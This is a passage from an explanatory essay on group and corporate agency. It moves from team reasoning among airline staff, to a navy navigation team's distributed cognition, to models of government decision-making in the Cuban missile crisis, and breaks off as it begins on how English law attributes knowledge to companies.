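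Team reasoning helps less in the minimum-effort game than in Hi-Lo, where High is the best choice even if the other player decides by tossing a coin. Suppose each of the four employees may or may not think as a member of the team, and anyone who doesn't will keep working 0 hours. A sensible team reasoner will look for the plan that is best for the team given that some members may not follow it. If the plan is to work 10 hours, each person who follows it loses 50 points, and everyone gains 60 points only if all four follow it. On average, the team gains only if each member is at least 94 per cent likely to follow the plan, the same threshold as for an employee who reasons alone.

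A team reasoner at Continental would therefore have needed some assurance that others were thinking about the airline the same way. A bonus paid to everyone can provide that assurance, and so can a leader everyone hears. This may be why the size of the bonus mattered so little in Brandts and Cooper's experiment, though they were not testing for team reasoning.

Tests of team reasoning have had mixed results. Choosing High in Hi-Lo is weak evidence for it, since other theories can also explain the choice. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) used games in which team reasoners and individual reasoners should choose differently, because the best outcome for the group was not an equilibrium. Most players chose as team reasoners would. *Explaining focal points* (Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 2010) compared team reasoning with a rival theory,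 in which players try to guess what others would pick if they gave it little thought. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival. The paper concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision.

### Whether members have to share the goal

Many employees never ask what "we" should do. The management researcher Jody Hoffer Gittell compared airline staff at two sites, and slides on the Minneapolis Fed's website quote some of them. At one site, somebody said that nine out of ten ramp workers "don't care what happens" as long as they get their cheque, though planes still left from there. At the other, people kept checking their watches to get the plane out on time.

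Scott Shapiro argues that large groups can act together even if many of the participants are alienated, meaning that they don't care whether the joint activity succeeds. Bratman's painters each intend that they paint the house, but on Shapiro's account a baggage handler needs to intend much less. The handler only has to accept a part in a plan that someone has designed for the group, and not get in the way of others carrying out their parts. Wages or fear of dismissal may be the only motive. Shapiro thinks this is why large undertakings need authority. People who shared a goal might work out a plan among themselves, but alienated participants need someone to tell them what to do and settle their disputes.

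Pettit's requirement of acquiescence is similarly undemanding. He distinguishes acting knowingly from acting deliberately. Someone who climbs dangerous mountains knows that they are risking their health, but risking it is not their aim. Likewise, a worker may load bags only for the money while knowing that it helps the airline to run. Pettit counts this as intentional enough, even if the worker resents the job and took it only because they had no acceptable alternative.

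Continental's pilots show how limited acquiescence can be. Aviation Week's *Pilots Spurn On-Time Bonus From Continental* reports that the airline's 4,000 pilots turned down the $65 bonus for February on their union's advice. They had done their part in meeting the target by flying the planes, but they would not accept the reward. If they had refused to fly, Continental could not have pursued its goal at all.

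Requiring only that members know they contribute seems to let in too many people. The contractors' staff at some of Continental's airports also knew that their work helped its planes to leave, yet few people would count them as members of the company. Such knowledge may be necessary for membership, but it can't be sufficient. A natural further requirement is that members take their instructions from someone authorised to speak for the group, which would exclude the contractors' staff because they took theirs from the contractor. Membership would then depend more on an organisation's structure than on anyone's attachment to it.

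List and Pettit think that members often go further than acquiescence and identify with the group. They then let its attitudes guide them automatically, unless some "red light" makes them stop and think. An employee who would personally prefer lower fares can raise them at work because the company wants to. *Agent-Switching, Plight Inescapability, and Corporate Agency* compares this to a father who wants his children to be happy but does his best to bankrupt them at Monopoly, then goes back to his usual aims when the game is over.

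*Agent-Switching, Plight Inescapability, and Corporate Agency* goes on to argue that people cannot switch in this way between acting for themselves and acting for a company with a mind of its own. It starts from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's point that people can never escape having to act, because choosing to do nothing is also a choice. Unless something external prevents it, a person can always act fully as an individual, on their own aims and reasons. It would follow that nobody can set their own agency aside and act on an aim that belongs only to the company. But people do take part fully in what companies do, so the paper concludes that a company's aims must in some sense reduce to the aims of individuals, as reductionists say.

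The first step is plausible, and List and Pettit accept something close to it, since they hold that people cannot give up their identity as individuals. But it does not follow that switching is impossible. A gate agent may close the door on time all week because the company wants punctual flights, and then hold a plane for a sick passenger without asking anyone. She could have held the plane on any other day, so she was always responsible for what she did. But her own aims may not explain why she closed the door at 9.15 instead of 9.20, just as the buyer's values in Hess's example did not explain the choice of a polluting supplier. A reductionist will want to trace the airline's timetable and target back to Bethune and the people who work with him, so the dispute is again about whether a company's aims are more than its managers' aims.

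The objection is stronger against identification than against acquiescence. An employee who follows the company's rules to earn a wage has not switched to anyone else's point of view, so there is no switch to explain. If companies can run on acquiescence alone, realists could give up the claim that members adopt the company's attitudes as their own. They would still have to show that an aim can belong to the company when the people who carry it out treat it only as part of their job.

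## A navy ship's navigation team: goal-directed work that no one person directs in full

A gate agent at Continental knew that the plane was supposed to leave on time, but a sailor on the bridge of a navy ship can help to work out where the ship is without thinking about that question. In 1984, Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and yacht navigator employed by a US Navy research centre, began to study how crews do this. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) uses recordings of sailors at work to describe the navigation team of a ship he calls the *Palau*. He analyses the whole team as one system that computes. This approach, the study of distributed cognition, treats the mental work of a task as spread over several people and their tools.

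### One position fix

At sea, one person usually navigates alone. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a team takes over when the ship enters port or has little room to manoeuvre, because the calculations may then be too much for one person. On the *Palau*, up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes, the time a ship moving at 10 knots takes to travel half a nautical mile. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe who does what in *Review Symposium*.

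| Who | Main tools | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship | Alidade (a sight with a compass scale) | Sight three landmarks between them and report the direction of each in degrees |
| Recorder, on the bridge | Intercom, bearing log | Writes the numbers down and repeats them aloud |
| Plotter, beside the recorder | Chart, hoey (a kind of protractor) | Draws a line through each landmark in the reported direction; the ship is where the lines cross |
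| Fathometer operator | Fathometer (depth sounder) | Measures and records the depth of the water |
| Navigator and assistant | Chart and logs | Supervise the others and interpret the results |

The gyrocompass, which points to true north, supplies the scale in each alidade. A bearing taker who sees a tower to the north-east reads off three digits, such as 036, and says them into the intercom. Blomberg's *Macrocognition*, a review of a book by the philosopher Bryce Huebner, quotes Hutchins's remark that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, these steps compute the ship's position.

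The tools make it possible to divide the work like this. In a passage that Bruno Latour quotes in the same symposium, Hutchins argues that they turn the task into a different one that people find easier, rather than strengthening anybody's mental abilities. People on the *Palau* read a scale, write down a number or draw a line, so nobody has to judge a position by eye. Hutchins contrasts this with Micronesian navigators, who sail without charts and keep track of their position by picturing how islands move against the stars. It would be much harder to divide that skill among several people.

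The senior members of the team understand more than their own step because many of them have done the other jobs. But even they do not know everything happening at any moment, and the navigator works mainly from what others have written on the chart and in the logs.

### When the compass failed

While the *Palau* was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. The bearing takers could still sight landmarks, but the alidades now gave only the angle between each landmark and the ship's bow. To get a direction the plotter could draw, someone had to add the magnetic compass heading to that angle and correct for deviation and variation. Deviation is the compass error caused by the ship's own steel, which changes with the ship's heading. Variation is the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world.

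True bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Suppose a tower is 50° to the right of the bow, the compass shows 330°, the deviation is 2° east and the variation is 14° east. These add up to 396°, and subtracting a full circle of 360° gives a true bearing of 036°.

Each sum is easy, but a fix needs three of them, and the ship keeps moving. Doing the sums separately takes nine additions. Adding the two corrections to the compass heading first, and then adding the result to each of the three angles, takes only five, as long as the ship holds its heading in the meantime. One person can also work out the heading while another adds in the angles. A planner with time to study the problem might well have organised the work this way.

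The *Palau*'s team had to reorganise while it worked. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a "rather chaotic search" through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out, after which the team settled into a stable arrangement that in hindsight looked like the work of a good designer. The members thought some of it through, but Hutchins argues that the division of mental work arose without reflection, as each person adjusted to what seemed necessary at his own post. For example, a plotter waiting for a number might do one of the additions himself, and the recorder might then leave it to him the next time.

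Hutchins concludes that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it. The evidence supports the claim that the team was working in the new way before any member could have described it, but not the stronger claim that the organisation had an insight.

Even so, the navigators kept working towards a shared goal in a different way from the judges and the airline's employees. The judges needed a voting procedure, and Continental's employees needed a bonus or a leader to make them all act at once. The navigators already had procedures and tools that directed them towards the same result, and they could make up for the loss of the compass without voting on who should do what or waiting for someone to assign the new jobs.

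Earlier planning still helped the crew a great deal. Their training had taught them what a good position fix looks like, so they could tell whether a new arrangement was working. Crews also expect to lose instruments. *Batten the Hatches* (2026), a study of how 16 military mariners would respond to a cybersecurity incident, found that ten would bring in extra people, partly so that each person could keep to one task. This is a deliberate reorganisation, unlike the one Hutchins describes. Five were uncomfortable operating without GPS, and several thought electronic navigation had weakened the traditional skills they would have to fall back on. A crew that had lost those skills would be less able to adjust. We also cannot learn from a single incident, however carefully recorded, how often a chaotic search ends well.

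### How the team catches its mistakes

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. The teams caught and corrected virtually all the errors themselves, so the finished positions showed little sign of them.

The plotting method catches many of these errors. Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter always draws three, which normally form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle gets bigger. For example, if a tower is two nautical miles away and the bearing taker reports 063 instead of 036, the plotter's line will miss the ship's true position by about nine-tenths of a mile. The size of the triangle doesn't show which line is wrong, so it helps if the plotter knows what kinds of mistakes bearing takers make.

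The plotter usually does know, because sailors begin with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering information, and move on to processing it. The numbers pass through these jobs in the same order, so whoever receives a faulty number has probably done the job that produced it. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody planned this overlap in knowledge, although it makes errors much easier to find and explain.

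They give the example of a ship that was directly west of its harbour at noon. Someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of these lengths from the harbour entrance. But the ship could get home by four from that point only if it was already there at noon. A more experienced sailor who had been watching pointed out the mistake. If the ship was an hour from harbour, it had three hours to spare, so it could go west for another hour and a half before turning back.

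This kind of checking requires people to see or hear one another's work, which can distract them from their own. Some ships have an evaluator who only watches for errors, but that leaves one person fewer to do the calculations. A heavy workload causes more errors and leaves less attention for noticing them, and the loss of the gyrocompass increased the workload.

People who share the same information may make the same mistake. Bearing takers often act as "meter readers", reporting digits without thinking about the direction they stand for. The plotter, who has to think about directions, notices errors that the bearing takers miss. Hutchins ran computer simulations of communicating groups and concluded that more communication is not always better. The navy has a further check. In *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a thread on a mariners' forum, someone who knew US Navy bridges from 1972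 to 1987 confirms Hutchins's description but adds that a separate team plots the ship's position by radar at the same time.

### Does the team itself think?

Hutchins holds that groups can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of their members. Huebner goes further in his book *Macrocognition*. He argues that some groups literally have minds, though mostly very simple ones, and that this navigation team and its tools together form a genuine cognitive system.

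Tollefsen's review of *Macrocognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the conditions. The group must behave flexibly and pass the interpretive test of agency, which Tollefsen herself defends. It must also be built like a mind, which in Huebner's view is a network of specialised parts. Each part does a limited job and passes on its results in a form that others can use without knowing how they were produced. The *Palau*'s team fits this quite well. The plotter can use the number 036 without having seen the tower, and the team responded flexibly to the breakdown.

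Huebner does not count a group as having a mind if its members have the same kind of ability as the group and its calculations are no more sophisticated than theirs. Blomberg points out that this excludes List and Pettit's groups. Each of the three judges can assess the contract and the breach and draw the conclusion, which is all the court does. The rule may also exclude the navigation team, since one sailor can fix a ship's position alone on the open sea. Huebner could reply that no individual could keep up with the work in a harbour. But the team may only be doing more calculations in the same time, not more sophisticated ones.

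Another difficulty is that the plotter seems to know where the ship is. Huebner maintains that "no individual crew member represents the ship's location" and that the marks on the chart represent it as a result of everyone's work. Blomberg finds it more natural to say that the plotter represents the location when he looks at the crossing lines. Huebner answers that the plotter's understanding depends on smaller processes in the brain and on shared conventions about charts, so there is no special reason to count it as the only real representation.

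Blomberg accepts that the lines can mean something to the plotter and also play a part in the team as a system. But this makes the team a cognitive system only in the sense that a beehive is one, where the lines on the chart work like the dances bees use to show each other where to find food. For the lines to mean to the team what they mean to the plotter, the team would have to be sensitive to the standards that make a chart right or wrong. Blomberg would look for evidence of this in how the team deals with other agents, which Hutchins's fix cycle does not cover.

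In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that we need group minds at all. He argues that we should believe in a group's mental states only if they explain something or we have some independent reason to think they exist. Suppose Microsoft hires someone called Sally. The thoughts and actions of the people on the hiring committee and in human resources, together with the letters and payments they send, explain everything that happens, so attributing an intention to Microsoft itself adds nothing to the explanation.

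Rupert's argument is easy to apply to the *Palau*, which he does not discuss. One sailor saw the tower, another heard the number, and a third knew how to draw the line. What these sailors perceived and knew, together with the alidade, the intercom and the chart, seems to explain the position fix in full. Even the new division of labour came from individuals adjusting to what was happening around them, as Hutchins himself says.

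Huebner's main reply is that this argument proves too much, because if the parts made the whole superfluous, a complete account of the plotter's brain would make the plotter's beliefs superfluous too. In *Distributing cognition* (2008), he argues that the representations in a person's mind often depend on representations in simpler subsystems, and that a group's representations can arise in a similar way.

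Rupert sees two differences between individuals and groups. First, people have independent evidence that individuals have mental states, from their own experience and from their success in predicting one another. Second, explaining a person through brain cells means switching from psychology to another kind of science, which may miss patterns that psychology can describe. Explaining a group through its members requires no such switch, because both explanations are psychological, so the group's beliefs add nothing to what the members' beliefs already explain.

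Rupert's *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011) discusses arguments for group cognition from effects that no individual intended, and the *Palau*'s new routine looks like such an effect. Rupert's example is a flock of birds with two feeding sites, one containing 80 per cent of the food. About 80 per cent of the birds will go there, which is efficient for the flock. But each bird divides its own visits in roughly the same proportion, so the flock's behaviour is just the sum of what its members do. The navigators are a harder case, because what each one did depended on what the others had just done.

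However, a group can produce an effect that none of its members intended without being an agent. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, considers people who cross a lawn between university buildings. Each prefers a short route but also likes to follow a path that others have worn. Under the right conditions, they create a network of paths close to the shortest possible total length, a hard mathematical problem that none of them was trying to solve. As with the painted house, Ludwig sees many agents here but no group agent. Button (1997), in *Cognition In The Wild*, makes the related complaint that Hutchins's description of what the navigators do would be just as convincing without any talk of computation and group cognition.

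Rupert regards the question as empirical, and researchers could help answer it by recording many crews that had lost their gyrocompasses. If crews with different skills and ideas about what to do kept arriving at the same division of labour, the structure of the team and its task would predict the outcome better than the members' thoughts did. This would favour Huebner, because a fact about the team would partly explain the outcome. Rupert could still attribute the pattern to similar training, so the researchers would need to include crews whose training differed. If the division of labour varied with who was on duty and what they were thinking, the evidence would favour Rupert.

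The ship's command, not the navigation team, sets the destination. The team provides positions for the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movements. Huebner refuses to attribute a mind to an organisation that serves only the goals of a powerful few. Blomberg takes this rule to apply when all the intelligence in the organisation comes from those few. That is not true of the *Palau*, where the captain relies on positions that other people have worked out.

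The team can therefore be a good example of group cognition without being a good example of a group that chooses its own goals. If the harbour closed, the navigators would keep fixing the ship's position while someone else decided what to do. A company's board, by contrast, could change the company's goals as well as how it pursues them. Blomberg suggests that such a company might be responsible for its decisions even if it lacked the mind-like structure that Huebner requires, as long as it reliably responded to other people as a responsible agent should.

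## The Cuban missile crisis: when a government does and does not act as one mind

The captain of the *Palau* could walk over to the plotter and ask where the ship was. A head of government also relies on people who each know part of what is happening, but most of them are far away and work for organisations with their own aims. Journalists write that "Moscow" wants something or that "Washington" fears it, as though each capital had one mind. Scholars have argued for decades about whether either government acted with one mind during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

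In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, whose government the United States had tried to overthrow in 1961. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later and gathered a group of advisers, known as the ExCom, to discuss what to do. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of weapons bound for Cuba and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On the 26th Khrushchev offered to do so if the United States promised not to invade. On the 27th he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey, and Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba. That evening Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, and his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev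 announced the withdrawal the next day.

### Three ways to explain a government

Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compares a scholar of foreign policy to someone watching chess on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer will naturally assume that one player is choosing the moves to win. After several games, however, the viewer might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who want different things, share control of the pieces, and bargain over every move. Each of these guesses corresponds to a model of government.

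| Model | Who acts | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | The state, as a single reasoner | Actions that serve the state's goals, given what it knows | Actions that serve no goal it plausibly had, or that work against each other |
| Organisational | Armed forces, ministries and agencies | Each organisation does what its routines provide for, and changes only slowly | Organisations quickly drop or invent routines when leaders ask |
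| Bargaining | Officials with different posts and interests | Officials argue for what suits their posts, and the result is one that nobody fully intended | One person gets the policy he or she wanted without having to trade for it |

The rational actor model is hard to refute, because an analyst can usually find some goal that an action would serve. Allison cites Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, who reasoned that fewer, cheaper missiles would have been enough to defend Cuba, and concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that a rational agent can have several goals at once. Khrushchev may have sent the missiles partly to protect Cuba, even if they were not the best way to do it.

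Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971 and revised it in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, who had helped transcribe Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom. They could therefore draw on much better evidence about the crisis, but they changed the models little. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, contends that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the conceptual problems of the first.

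### Why nobody hid the missile sites

The Soviet Union took great care to ship the missiles in secret. Its troops then laid out the sites in the same pattern they used at home and left them in plain view of American planes. A single reasoner who wanted secrecy would hardly have hidden the shipments and then left the sites exposed.

Allison attributed the contradiction between the secret shipping and the uncamouflaged missile sites to different organisations doing each job. Intelligence officers handled the shipping, and secrecy was part of their routine. The rocket forces built the sites without camouflage, as they always had, because they had never needed it inside the Soviet Union. Bendor and Hammond find this explanation interesting but add that there may have been sound engineering reasons for the usual layout.

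Soviet veterans later gave a different account. Khrushchev meant to keep the missiles hidden until November. A delegation that visited Cuba before the missiles arrived had reported that palm trees would conceal them. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, wrote that only someone who knew nothing about the equipment could have believed this. The rocket crews found that the groves were thin, and they had to work in great heat to a tight deadline. They hid their equipment better after Kennedy's speech.

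On this evidence, routine is at most part of the explanation. Khrushchev and the rocket crews both wanted secrecy, but he had approved the plan based on a false report, and nobody who knew better corrected it in time. Bendor and Hammond point out that people with identical goals can still find it very hard to coordinate because each sees something different. They fault Allison for building conflicting goals into his organisational model, which makes such failures harder to recognise.

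### Why the United States chose a blockade

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) lists six options the ExCom considered: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone, and a blockade. The advisers dropped the approach to Castro because he did not control the missiles. They set invasion aside as a first step because they could still invade after trying something else. Kennedy was not interested in doing nothing or in diplomacy alone, which left the air strike and the blockade.

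Allison thought that air force routines had helped to decide between an air strike and a blockade. The air force had no plan for a surgical strike, only one for a massive attack before an invasion, so it talked of some 500 sorties when the Americans knew of only about 40 missile sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a strike would hit them all. By the time civilian experts found that the missiles could not be moved as quickly as the air force had assumed, Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

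Krasner doubts that a more optimistic air force would have changed the outcome. Robert Kennedy disliked the idea of an American Pearl Harbor, and the president could still order a strike if the blockade failed. The president also had reason to distrust military estimates after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before. Even if the missiles could not move, some might have been hidden. The Americans flew 20 high-altitude missions before the president's speech and 85 low-level ones after it, which suggests they doubted that the earlier photographs showed everything.

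Allison also thought that a quarrel between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the air force over who should fly the U-2s had delayed the discovery of the missiles. On 4 October a committee approved a flight over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. If that flight had come three weeks earlier, he argued, Kennedy would have had more time to consider alternatives. Krasner replies that the quarrel accounts for only five of the ten days. A U-2 set out on 9 October but its engine failed, and then the weather was bad. The committee had restricted flights in September because it feared that losing a plane would embarrass the president and force an end to the flights. That was a concern about the national interest, so it fits the rational actor model.

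The bargaining model does worse. Allison is associated with the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' posts predict what they will argue for. But Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was among the more cautious advisers, while his generals wanted to use force. Others in the ExCom, such as former secretary of state Dean Acheson, had no department to defend. Allison allowed that personality and national interest matter too, but Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, reports the criticism that a model with so many influences cannot predict when any one of them will prevail. Bendor and Hammond make the same complaint about the model as a whole, and think a model with fewer variables would explain more.

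Bendor and Hammond also separate disagreement about goals from disagreement about facts. Two advisers may both want the missiles gone without a war, yet disagree about whether bombing them would start one. They have a reason to persuade each other but no obvious reason to bargain. The bargaining model implies that the blockade was a compromise nobody intended, including Kennedy. Bendor and Hammond find no evidence in Allison's account that Kennedy preferred anything else.

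Krasner adds that presidents shape the bureaucracy they bargain with. They choose department heads, can dismiss them, and decide whose advice to hear. Allison thought Kennedy could not have settled for diplomacy without ruining himself politically. Krasner thinks this mistakes a limit on Kennedy for a limit on the presidency, since another president might have accepted the political damage. He also worries that Allison's account excuses leaders, because if nobody can control the government, voters have no reason to punish a president for what it does.

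Hoyt proposes that the bargaining model applies only if a group makes the decision, its members disagree, and no single member can settle the matter. The missile crisis therefore fits the model poorly, because Kennedy could decide alone. In Hoyt's view, he did so with little direct involvement in the ExCom's discussions.

The recordings support the first half of this judgement but not the second. On 16 October Kennedy expected to bomb at least the missile sites. He took part in a long ExCom meeting on the morning of the 18th, although Hoyt describes him as absent. Late that night he dictated a note on how opinion had moved from a strike towards a blockade. Kennedy made the decision himself, but he changed his mind during a discussion in which others supplied many of the facts and arguments.

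### Unity does not make a state predictable

A government can behave in surprising ways and still be one agent. Bendor and Hammond show this with a simple game in which the Soviet Union chooses whether to put missiles in Cuba and the United States chooses whether to inspect the island closely. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States.

| | Soviet missiles | No missiles |
|---|---|---|
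| Close inspection | 1 | −1 |
| Casual inspection | −1 | 2 |

The Soviet Union would rather place missiles if the inspection is casual and hold back if it is close. Suppose neither side can see the other's choice. If the Americans always inspected closely, the Soviet Union would place no missiles and the effort would be wasted, but if they never did, it would place them. No pair of definite choices is stable, so the only equilibrium is for each side to choose at random with specific probabilities.

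The Soviets have to place missiles with a probability *p* that makes close and casual inspection equally good for the Americans. Close inspection is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and casual inspection is worth −*p* + 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. So even if both states were perfectly unified and rational, an observer who knew all their preferences could say only that missiles were somewhat more likely than not.

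Allison's organisational model has the opposite problem, because it makes organisations too predictable. It assumes that simple routines produce simple behaviour, and Bendor and Hammond give several counterexamples. In one, a rule turns each year's number *x* into 3.7*x*(1 − *x*) the next year. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, with no obvious pattern. Chess also has few rules, yet nobody can foresee every game, and a navy has many more kinds of ships and procedures than chess has pieces.

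Routines can also make an organisation more capable than its members. If three teams work independently on a problem and each has an even chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Bendor and Hammond ask how the United States could have photographed the missiles or run a blockade if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. Routines let a large group carry out its decisions, as the position fix did for the *Palau*. David Welch's *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992) found only weak evidence that routines had determined what leaders chose.

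### Three incidents on 27 October

Allison's organisational model is more useful for explaining what happens after leaders decide, as Krasner concedes. On 27 October, which many regard as the most dangerous day of the crisis, both leaders were trying to avoid a war while people under their command did things that could have started one.

An American pilot, Charles Maultsby, had flown a U-2 towards the North Pole to collect air samples, part of a regular programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard for him to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off to protect him. Nobody had thought to cancel the flight. Kennedy reportedly said that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

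The same day, a Soviet missile destroyed another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. In the recording of the ExCom's meeting, Kennedy and McNamara interpret this as an escalation by the Soviet government. But two Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order after failing to reach their commander, and Moscow had not approved it. The Soviet defence minister later told the commanders in Cuba that they had been too hasty. The ExCom had agreed beforehand to attack an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held the attack back.

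Near the blockade line, American destroyers were dropping practice charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but it seems never to have reached the submarine. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was out of contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun. According to one man on board, he ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Survivors disagree about how close he came to firing. The submarine surfaced, and the Americans let it go.

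Later evidence corrects some of the early claims about Kennedy's loss of control. Krasner, following Allison, writes that the navy was forcing submarines to the surface before Kennedy knew that it had found any. But in the recording of 24 October, McNamara explains to Kennedy how the navy would use practice depth charges to signal submarines to surface. Kennedy didn't know that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, which made the procedure much more dangerous. Allison also suggested that the navy had failed to move the blockade line closer to Cuba when Kennedy ordered it to, but historians who checked naval records have disputed this.

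Mistakes like these do not prove that a government is not an agent. Pettit's robot can knock over a glass and still be an agent. Unlike the robot's arm, however, the generals and the submarine's captain had to judge for themselves whether a war had started. Their governments kept acting more or less as single agents because someone could find out what a part was doing and stop it in time. Kennedy heard about Anderson's plane before the air force could retaliate, and the attack needed his approval. Moscow learned of the shooting too late to prevent Anderson's death, but it could prevent another shooting. It could not reach the submarine at all, so restraint there depended on the people on board.

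The ExCom took a decision by two generals for the policy of a unified government, but some of its members also made the opposite mistake and saw a split in that government when Khrushchev had only changed his mind. His letter of the 26th was long and emotional, and the next day's message was more formal and asked for more. These members suspected that colleagues in Moscow had overruled him. Soviet records that later became available indicate that Khrushchev was behind both messages. He had come to think an American invasion less likely and decided to ask for a better deal. Both mistakes show that a state's outward behaviour can be poor evidence of how unified it is.

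This makes it hard to give a single answer to whether a government is an agent. On Jørgensen and colleagues' test, a model with one Soviet decision-maker would do fairly well at predicting the withdrawal of the missiles, which Khrushchev ordered and his forces carried out, but badly at predicting the loss of Anderson's plane.

### Are states persons?

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, argues in *The State as Person in International Theory* (2004) that states are persons, at least in the sense of having beliefs and aims of their own. He also considers whether they might be conscious, a question also raised about the United States. In an earlier book, *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt based the agency of states on people's shared idea that the state is one agent and on a decision structure, like French's, that determines whose decisions count as the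 state's.

The blockade fits this account well. Thousands of sailors stopped or followed ships because an order from the president counted as an order from the United States, whatever they thought of Kennedy or the plan. Their private aims alone would not explain why they all acted on the same day.

But the generals who shot down Anderson's plane met Wendt's conditions too. They saw themselves as acting for the Soviet Union and accepted its chain of command. The conditions help explain why the Soviet Union was an agent, but we cannot use them to decide whether the shooting was its act. Wendt could answer that the order broke the rules of the decision structure and so was not the state's own. That distinction was of little use to the ExCom, which could not see those rules at work. Other states usually hold a government responsible for what its forces do, whoever gave the order.

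Pettit's *The State* (2023) starts from the view that a state's function is to establish and maintain a system of law that gives citizens some security against one another and against the state itself. He argues that a state can do this reliably only if it is organised as a corporate agent, whose officials act on a consistent set of purposes and judgements. Unlike Hobbes, he denies that such an agent needs a single sovereign. A legislature, courts and an executive can check one another and still form one agent, provided the constitution makes them respond to each other's decisions.

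During the crisis the United States looked more like Hobbes's model than Pettit's. Kennedy told the leaders of Congress about the blockade only shortly before he announced it on television, and several of them wanted an invasion instead. Only a few members of the ExCom knew about the promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. The United States kept the promise in April 1963, though most of the people who dismantled the missiles cannot have known about it. Kennedy had committed the whole state, and its ordinary chain of command was enough to carry out his promise.

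A realist who followed Krasner might therefore say that the agent in October 1962 was Kennedy rather than the state, as in Pettit's case of a group ruled by a dictator. But Kennedy's orders had force only because he held an office defined by the constitution, and he had to expect questions from Congress and the voters afterwards. Pettit can say that these later checks help make the state one agent over the years, even if one person speaks for it during a crisis. The checks work well for a bad law, which a court can strike down or a new legislature can repeal, but they would not have helped if the captain of B-59 had fired his torpedo.

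## Companies on trial: how the law decides what an organisation knew and intended

Kennedy's advisers could only guess whether the Soviet government had meant to shoot down Anderson's plane, but a criminal court that tries a company has to answer this kind of question. Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act, so prosecutors must prove that the accused knew or intended something, or acted dishonestly. The British judge Robert Walker (2015), in *Metaphor and Metaphysics in Company Law*, repeats an old epigram that a company has "no body to be burned and no soul to be damned". A company acts only through people, who may know and want different things.

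Courts use rules of attribution to determine whose acts and states of mind count as a company's own. Some offences do not require such a rule. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, an employer may be liable for a road traffic offence simply because an employee committed it at work. This is vicarious liability, which applies mainly to offences that require no guilty mind. To convict a company of fraud, prosecutors have usually had to show that the company itself was dishonest.

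### Washing powder in Northwich

English judges first treated the minds of a company's most senior people as the mind of the company. In *Lennard's Carrying Company* (1915), a ship went aground after its engines failed because of poor maintenance, and the cargo was lost. The company that owned the ship could avoid paying if the loss happened without its "actual fault or privity". Lord Haldane reasoned that if Mr Lennard, who managed the ship for the company, was the company's "directing mind", his fault was the company's own. In 1956 Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as the brain and ordinary employees as the hands.

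The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this idea to a large company in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a pensioner, Mr Coane, had to pay full price for Radiant washing powder at Tesco's shop in Northwich, although a poster there advertised it at 2s. 11d., a shilling below the normal price. The specially marked packets had sold out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking that shelf. Coane complained to an inspector, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

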